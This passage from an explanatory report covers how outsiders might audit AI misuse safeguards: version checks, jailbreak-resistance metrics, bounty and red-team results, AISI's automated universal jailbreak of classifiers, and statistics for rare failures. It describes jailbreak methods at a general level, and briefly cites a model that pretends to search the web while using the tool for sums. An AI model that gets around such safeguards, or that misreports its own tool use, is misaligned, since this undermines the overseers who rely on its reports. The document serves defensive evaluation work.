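A finding is of little use to customers if the company serves them a different version from the one the auditor examined. British officials ran into this problem when they arranged a review of source code from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined the code of its equipment for UK telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. From 2014 an oversight board, which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired, reported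 every year on the centre's work.

The reviewers learned a lot about the quality of Huawei's engineering. In its 2019 report, the board described one product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, some of them old. With so many copies, it is easy to fix a flaw in one and leave it in another. British officials didn't think the Chinese government was behind the defects. The board also reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had raised the year before, and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

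Some of that doubt arose because Huawei's process for turning source code into working software was so disorderly that the board could not be confident that the code under review was the code running in British networks. By then, the centre had been examining Huawei's products for more than eight years.

AI companies could avoid some of this with standard tools. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. If someone changes even one of a model's billions of weights, the hash changes completely, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. An auditor can record the hashes of the weights, the classifiers, the system prompt and the settings, and check them against the company's files months later. A match proves that the files are the same, but not that the company's servers are using them.

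Programmers also have to compile source code into a program that a computer can run, and compiling the same code twice often produces programs that differ in trivial ways, such as their timestamps. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so an auditor can compile the code they reviewed and check that the program's hash matches that of the one on the company's servers. That would have addressed the board's doubts about Huawei. It doesn't work for the weights, because repeating a frontier training run would cost far too much and small rounding differences would probably produce different weights anyway. An auditor could repeat a short stretch of training between two saved snapshots and see whether the result is close to the second snapshot, but this is a weaker check.

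An auditor can use secure-hardware attestation to find out what software a server is actually running. A special processor hashes the software as it starts up, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the audited version. Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. It publishes the hashes of the software, and its customers' devices send data only to servers whose attestation matches a published version.

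Attestation would suit a fast-changing service like Fable 5, because outsiders could at least see when something had changed. But the signed hash covers only what the company chooses to include. If the software fetches its thresholds or its list of exempt accounts after starting up, someone could change them without changing the hash. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also broken the protections of secure processors, and an AI company or its cloud provider has that access.

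Statistical identity tests need no special hardware. The tester sends the same questions many times to the audited model and to the public service, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and which many companies offer as a service. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so a mismatch needn't mean that anyone was cheating.

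Ordinary questions would be unlikely to reveal that a company had switched off a classifier, because classifiers flag very few of them. The tester would have to include requests that ought to trigger the classifier. The tester should also use ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised the auditor's account could send its requests to the audited version and everyone else's to another.

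## How misuse safeguards are measured

After confirming that the classifier under review is the one customers get, an auditor needs to find out how well it works. Companies publish several kinds of figures about this, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a persistent attacker can sometimes get harmful answers within a few hours from a model that refuses nearly every question on a standard list of harmful requests.

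### Seven measures and what they miss

Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that can be reused to defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. One forbidden answer matters less, because a project such as making a weapon takes many answers.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a fixed test set | Harmful test requests refused ÷ harmful test requests sent |
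| Attack success rate | Attack attempts that get a harmful answer ÷ all attack attempts |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Hours of skilled work until a tester finds a technique that answers a set share of the forbidden questions |
| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests |
| Added computing cost | (Computing with the safeguard − computing without it) ÷ computing without it |
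| Time from detection to ban | Time of the ban − time the company first detected the misuse, usually given as a median |
| Repeat offending after a ban | Banned people who return and misuse the service again ÷ all banned people |

The refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests is easy to measure and repeat, so it is a good way to notice that an update has weakened a safeguard. But the requests on such a list are usually blunt, while a real attacker would disguise them, and the company may have trained the model on the list. The list can also miss whole topics. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

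An attack success rate can also cover disguised requests, but it is an average across techniques. The rate is 1% if one technique out of 100 always works and the rest never do, and it is also 1% if each technique works once in a hundred tries. The first case is much worse, because anyone who learns the technique that works can succeed with it every time.

The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is a closer measure of the effort an attacker would need. It depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and how well the company pays them. It also covers only the first discovery. Once somebody posts a jailbreak online, the next person may need just minutes to use it. If the testers find nothing, the hours they worked are only a lower limit on the time needed.

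To calculate a false-positive rate, someone has to decide which requests were harmless. The share of all traffic that a safeguard blocks is easier to report, but it includes requests that the safeguard was right to block. Either figure can be very low even if the safeguard constantly blocks harmless requests from one group, such as chemistry teachers.

The percentage a safeguard adds to computing costs depends heavily on whether the company compares it with the model running alone or with an older safeguard. The figure also leaves out any delay in answers and the wages of the staff who review flagged accounts.

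The time taken to ban a user is measured from detection, so it leaves out whatever the user did before then, as well as all the users the company never detects. Similarly, a company can count only the repeat offenders it recognises, so one with weak identity checks could truthfully report almost none. None of the seven measures shows how much harmful use gets through in practice, which also depends on how common harmful requests are in real traffic.

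### Five steps from the UK's AI Security Institute

In February 2025 AISI published a procedure that makes a company say what its safeguards are for before it measures them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The company turns its policies into claims that someone can test. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The company should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
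2. **Describe the safeguards.** System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop someone who is already using the model from getting harmful results. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards keep the rest working as attacks change. Protection against theft of the model is outside the procedure.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-teaming of single safeguards or of the whole system, fixed test sets, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the company has gathered.
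4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was strong enough at launch.
5. **Decide whether all this is enough.** The company writes down why the evidence and the plan satisfy the requirement. It shows the reasoning to outsiders for criticism, and may publish a redacted version.

An auditor could use the second step to spot omissions. For example, if a company lists bans among its safeguards but presents evidence only about its classifiers, it hasn't finished the third step.

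No company literally meets a requirement to "prevent" misuse, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A company therefore has to say how much misuse it would accept, and use its red-team results to show that the risk is below that level.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a company might do this. They imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. By "novice" they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the expected harm stays below a fixed threshold. Its argument rests on these premises:

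- The model can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route.
- The test requests are typical of what a novice on that route would need.
- The red-teamers are on average more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources, and earn a lot if they succeed.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use, and the model behaves the same way in both settings.
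- The company will keep the safeguards in place. If risk starts to approach the threshold, it will strengthen them or restrict the model within a month.

The red team tries to get answers to the test requests, and the developer records how many hours each tester spends evading safeguards to get each number of requests answered. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds time to a tester's score whenever the service would have banned them. To work out how much time to add, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. This also lets an auditor study repeat offending without relying on the company to recognise people who return.

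The developer then estimates risk with a simple formula:

*Risk per year = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × average chance that an attempt succeeds*

In this model, safeguards affect only the average chance of success, by using up the attacker's time. A novice who has had a given number of useful answers is equally likely to succeed with or without safeguards, but safeguards make those answers take longer to get. If the work takes 20 days with an unprotected AI model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up before then.

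Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a one-in-ten chance of success. If the work takes 20 days with the unprotected model and half of them would persist that long, the model leads to an average of one success a year. If the work takes 80 days with the protected model and only one in 20 would persist that long, the average falls to 0.1. The developer subtracts the successes it would expect if the model didn't exist, say 0.04 a year, multiplies the remaining 0.06 by the damage each success would do, and compares the result with the threshold.

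The developer repeats the red-teaming for as long as the model is on sale, because someone may find and share a universal jailbreak that reduces the 60 days to almost nothing. In a simulation with example figures, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared. A one-month limit for responding would be safe in that case, but too long for a threat that develops faster.

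The weakest part of the model is the estimate of how long attackers would persist. Red-teamers can measure the 60 days, but no test can show how many would-be mass murderers would give up before day 80. If one in four persisted instead of one in 20, the protected model would lead to 0.5 successes a year, five times as many, even with the same red-team results. The developer asks experts to estimate this share, the number of attempts and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model. It at least requires the developer to write down its guesses, so an auditor can change them and check whether the conclusion still holds.

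The argument also suits slow crimes better than fast ones. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that take more than two weeks, and they leave open how to handle harms that need few requests, which could include many cyberattacks. The premise about novices also fits cybercrime badly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around the safeguards. Some of those people will have plenty of skill and money.

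### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures on one defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Staff write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. A model without safeguards generates examples of allowed and forbidden content, and software creates variations, for instance by translating the examples. Staff then use the examples to train one classifier for requests and one for answers.

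Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to all of them. An automated grader counted an answer only if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer.

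The testers worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, of which nine succeeded on more than six of the ten questions and none succeeded on all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report succeeded on more than five.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a programming error had let testers see a short stretch of text after the classifier flagged the answer. The classifier itself had worked, and an auditor might find this kind of fault in the code around it by reading the source code.

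The prototype was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a cheaper, more lenient version aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it with thousands of automated attacks of kinds the classifiers had not been trained on. The model blocked 14% of these attacks with its trained refusals alone, and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

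These good results come from two different systems. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version, but the low refusal rate came from the other, which they never attacked. When Anthropic applied the newer method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues presented the successor in January 2026, and it closes much of that gap. Testers attacked the same system that Anthropic ran on a month of real traffic, where it scored conversations without blocking any. The testers now had eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" was any technique that got at least half the detail on more than five of them.

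| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic it would refuse | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
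| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the older one added about a quarter, as the 2025 version did.

The evidence on strength is less clear. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no technique that worked on all eight questions, whereas they had found four such techniques against the older design, after 27 hours on average. But the final version's lead over the two middle versions is based on a single vulnerability. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

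The two-stage version shows how much the results depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

They also compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the gain look larger than it probably is. When they measured the older design on real traffic themselves, it refused only 0.073%, and the two middle versions refused less than the final one. Most of the fall from 0.38% must therefore have a cause other than the change in design, such as different thresholds or a different list of forbidden topics.

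### What independent testers have found

AISI has been trying to break the leading companies' safeguards for more than two years. In one pair of tests, a red-teamer needed ten minutes to break a model's biology safeguards with a public jailbreak. Breaking the biology safeguards of a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

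The improvement is uneven across subjects, though. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, where a strict classifier also disrupts fewer harmless uses. Reporting only the five-hour figure would therefore badly overstate how well the model resists other harmful requests.

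More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

In February 2026 AISI reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* scored the answers by how much of the expected technical detail they contained. The average score on biological misuse questions rose from zero to 25.5% against Anthropic's defence, and to 68% after some further work on the prompts. It reached 75.6% against OpenAI's. Each attack cost a few hundred dollars to run. By AISI's count, people had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking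 Anthropic's system and had completely succeeded once.

The low price somewhat understates the difficulty of the attack. AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack also involved more than 600,000 queries to each company. AISI ran the OpenAI test from accounts that were exempt from bans, and an ordinary customer who triggered the classifier so often would probably have lost their account. The result is therefore much better evidence about the classifiers than about the whole service.

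It also makes the two ban measures more important. AISI thinks that better classifiers alone may not stop this kind of attack, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Whether that works depends on how soon the company acts on what it finds and whether the attacker can open another account. AISI told both companies before publishing, and each has since added specific countermeasures. A jailbreak still got past Fable 5's safeguards that summer.

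### Safeguards built in during training

Classifiers and bans don't stop someone who has their own copy of a model's weights. When a developer offers the weights for download, anyone can get a copy and remove the trained refusals with a little further training. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people already have, or take those copies back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's warning that the growing hacking skills of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer's main remaining safeguard is to produce a model that never learned the dangerous skill.

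The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released its weights by 4 November. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in two stages of training. Moonshot removed that material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

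Moonshot then used its own test to compare the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let an attacker run any code. The programs included the Linux kernel, and their usual defences were on.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
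|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival with downloadable weights | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor. Moonshot can fairly say that it made the model worse at hacking than it would have been, but not that the model is bad at hacking.

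Moonshot aimed only to avoid giving everyone a tool more dangerous than those already on the market, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need these skills, for example to check old code that nobody has reviewed for years. That position is reasonable, but such a closed model still has classifiers and a company that can ban users, so a downloadable model that matches its skill gives attackers something they did not have before.

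Removing dangerous material from training data may work better for biology than for hacking. A model can probably learn a lot about breaking software from learning to write it, while detailed knowledge of pathogens is easier to separate from everyday text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained from scratch on data without such knowledge. The models resisted acquiring it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

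Results from specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, from the company Scale, reports that further training can sometimes quickly restore the missing knowledge. In October 2026 AISI found that removing data from protein models was effective and selective, but that the effects did not necessarily survive further training. Dangerous sequences are often public, so an attacker can add them back. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that removing data slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

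When a model's weights can be downloaded, auditors need more than a test score from release day. They also need a measure, similar to expert-hours, of how much further training, data and skill it takes to restore the dangerous ability.

### How an auditor could recompute the figures

An auditor who has the test transcripts, the grader's scores and the thresholds can recompute a success rate in a minute. Most of the auditor's work is finding out how much the result depends on the company's choices.

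The choice of test set can affect the measured success rate of attacks more than the safeguard does. In the 2025 study, attacks on a model with only trained refusals succeeded 86% of the time on one set and about 14% on another. The first set contained only attacks that worked on an unprotected model. The second was a sample of what the human testers had typed, and even the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 16% of it, probably because testers had softened the questions to get them past the classifiers. With classifiers, the success rate was under 5% on the first set and 0.5% on the second. The versions of the model, the forbidden topics and the pass marks also differed, but a company could honestly report either figure. An auditor should therefore always run the same attacks on the unprotected model to see how many could have succeeded.

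Auditors should also check the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, for instance by writing very long answers that earned points for their length. Specialists could mark a sample of answers without seeing the automated scores, and the auditor could use their marks to work out how often the grader's scores were too high or too low. The auditor could also change the pass mark, which made a large difference to the prototype's results.

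Tuning a safeguard on the test attacks can inflate the result, just as training on them can. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe and a classifier using the weights that did best on the test data. Equal weights did almost as well, so this choice probably inflated the result very little. An auditor could determine whether it did by running private tests.

Testers' effort is harder to standardise. Anthropic estimated its testers' hours from usage logs and adjusted them using the testers' own reports, which may have overstated the hours. An auditor with the logs could redo the estimate. The auditor would also want to publish the testers' skills, pay and tools alongside the hours, and say whether the company could ban the testers.

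To measure wrongly refused requests, the auditor can sample blocked conversations, have people judge which were harmless, and report the results separately for groups such as chemists and security researchers. The auditor can measure the time to a ban by comparing timestamps in the logs. To learn about misuse that isn't in the logs, the auditor could open test accounts without telling the staff who review them, send requests that should lead to a ban, and try to return after being banned.

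Outsiders can't fully check Moonshot's comparison of the released K3.1 Pro with the version that scored 90.5%. Anyone with enough computing power can download the released model and run hacking tests on it, but only Moonshot has the other version and the test used to score both. An auditor would need access to that version and the test, and should also train the released model on security material and record how soon its score rises back to 90.5%.

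## Whether safeguards can be shown to work for hundreds of millions of users

A safeguard can stop every harmful request in a test and still fail several times a day in use, because testers send thousands of requests and the public sends billions. Statisticians have a simple rule for estimating how high the failure rate could plausibly be when a test finds no failures.

Suppose an auditor sends *n* harmful requests and the safeguard stops them all. The trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the safeguard stops every request is

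*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The auditor wants the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only one time in 20:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p ≈ 3/n*

By the rule of three, an auditor who runs *n* trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 3% after 100 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) at OpenAI use the same relation in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to calculate that a fault with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

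### A billion requests a day

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gets a billion requests a day, and one in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 10,000 malicious requests a day. An auditor runs 10,000 trials and the safeguard stops them all. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, so about three malicious requests a day, or roughly 1,100 a year, could get through. The true number might be zero, but the auditor can't tell from this test.

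With 3.65 million malicious requests a year, an auditor who wants to show that fewer than one gets through must show that the failure rate is below 1 in 3.65 million. That takes about 11 million trials without a failure, three times the number of yearly requests. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the auditor needs about 17 million trials.

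Automated testing with 11 million queries is plausible, since the UK's AI Security Institute sent more than 600,000 queries to each company in one of its attacks. But testers would also have to judge 11 million answers. If a grading program wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, people would have to check about 1,100 false failures.

Suppose the same company uses a classifier that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

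| Per day | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | about 998,990,000 |

The classifier raises about a million flags a day, and only 0.94% of them are correct. If each flag took one minute to review, the company would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read.

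A more accurate second classifier would help, so two-stage designs like Anthropic's make sense. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless requests it received and caught 95% of the malicious ones, reviewers would get about 19,000 cases a day, nearly half of them malicious. Missed attempts would rise from 500 to 975. In practice, the second classifier might do worse, because the harmless requests that reach it already looked suspicious, such as a virology student's homework.

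### Attackers who adapt and share

The example is too favorable to the company. The rule of three applies only if the test requests are a fair sample of what attackers will send, and attackers change their requests when they see what fails. Repeating an easy set of attacks a million times won't show how well the safeguard works against harder ones.

Testers who adapt their attacks keep finding ways past safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads). The UK institute's 2026 attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers are another example.

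Much cruder adaptation can also change test results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a campaign group's tests in which researchers posed as children. ChatGPT gave harmful responses 41% of the time, and the rate doubled to 82% when the testers used simple ways around the safeguards. The group chose the prompts, so neither figure measures how often real children's chats go wrong.

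An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that for some requests, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples. By the rule of three, if each try has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. Banning accounts after a few flagged requests makes this much harder.

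When people share jailbreaks, failures come in clusters. The three failures a day in the invented example could be spread evenly over time. But suppose the safeguard stops everything until somebody posts a universal jailbreak online. A tenth of each day's 10,000 malicious requests then use it successfully, and the company takes three days to block it, by which time the model has given 3,000 harmful answers. If this happens once every 1,000 days, the average is still three a day, but an auditor who ran 10,000 trials in an ordinary week would have seen no failures. Even eleven million trials wouldn't reveal the problem unless the testers happened to find the same technique.

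Testers have fewer independent trials than attempts. Someone who tries 50 techniques 200 times each has made 10,000 attempts, but attempts with the same technique tend to succeed or fail together. For predicting whether a new technique would work, the sample size is closer to 50, and by the rule of three, up to about 6% of similar techniques could still succeed. The sample also excludes techniques that nobody on the team has thought of.

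### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A pass-or-fail test also discards information about how close a failed request came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information. A model's output is partly random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The chance of a harmful answer is the request's "elicitation probability". Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the model's probability of writing one particular harmful answer.

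Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as they test more requests, and extend the trend to numbers too large to test. Engineers do something similar when they estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each request's elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
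2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of requests that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a line of this kind among the highest scores.
4. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, set *S* to 1/*n*, solve for *ψ*, and convert the score back into a probability.

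The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so they could compare forecasts from small samples with what happened in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

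They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, and found that it can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. For example, if each of 500,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

A rough estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is still far better than none. In the invented example, an auditor could use 3,650 test requests to forecast the worst of a year's 3.65 million. That is a thousandfold extrapolation, about the largest that Jones and colleagues tried. Most of their experiments tracked the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can reveal the same secret in many wordings. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers gave similar results.

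The forecast holds only if attackers send the same kinds of requests as the testers. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt, and they leave that problem for later work. An auditor can use their method to estimate how bad the worst of a million ordinary attempts would be, but not to predict new attacks that someone invents after studying earlier failures.

Newer methods estimate tiny probabilities with less computation. Estimating an event with a probability of about one in 100,000 may take a million ordinary samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Its method generates more continuations of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses importance sampling, in which a less safe model writes the answers and the researchers correct for the difference between the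 two models' probabilities. For example, if the unsafe model writes a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the real model is 10,000 times less likely to write it, the real probability is one in 100,000.

Both methods estimate how often a given request will succeed, so someone still has to supply the requests. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) describe the field as in its infancy and expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent once models are in use.

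### Estimating misuse from real traffic

Once a product is public, its maker can study what people send. Social media companies have for years published estimates of prevalence, the share of all use that is harmful. Meta samples views of posts on Facebook and Instagram and has at least two people judge each one. If they disagree, a third person decides.

Estimating the share of malicious requests takes a very large sample when they are rare. In the invented example, a random sample of 10 million requests would contain about 100 malicious ones, enough to estimate their share to within about 20%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) explains how Pinterest uses a smaller sample. Software scores each item for risk and exposure, and the company samples high-scoring items more often. An item that was 50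 times as likely to be in the sample counts for one-fiftieth as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased. A language model labels the sample every day, and staff check its accuracy against items with known labels. Outsiders can learn from the method, but Pinterest keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the estimate. If the labeller wrongly marked one harmless request in 10,000 as malicious, a sample of 10 million would contain about 1,000 false cases on top of the 100 real ones, and the estimate would be 11 times too high. Malicious requests marked as harmless are harder to find, because a well-disguised request looks harmless to the labeller too. The figures therefore cover recognisable misuse and tend to leave out the most skilled attackers.

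In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of mental distress. The internet ethicist Irina Raicu noted that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
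|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the numbers significantly. Clinicians who rated the model's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Although the figures describe people who may need help rather than people trying to cause harm, they show that a company can estimate behaviour that occurs in one message in 10,000, and that 0.07% of users is as many people as live in a large city.

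OpenAI's researchers have since tried to predict such rates before a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. They graded the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools, and later compared the predicted rates with those in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

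The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web but uses the search tool for sums. It was 21 times as common as predicted. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Overall, though, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

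This is useful for common faults but much less useful for rare misuse. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, three times the share of malicious requests in the invented example. Their data excluded business customers, the API, the coding product, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Someone planning a crime might well be in one of those groups. The researchers say traditional stress tests remain crucial for rare, severe risks.

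Outsiders usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of them. For three of the newer models, the rates of bad behaviour in these answers were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with using tools and carrying out long tasks as for other faults. An auditor without access to production logs could therefore get a rough idea of how a chatbot behaves in ordinary conversation. But people who volunteer their chats for research are probably not a good sample of those planning to misuse a model.

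Companies more often publish counts of the cases they caught. OpenAI reported 126,597 cases to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country, and no number of users or conversations behind the total. Such a count can rise because misuse is growing or because detection is improving. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on the effectiveness of its safeguards every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include.

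### Layers that fail together

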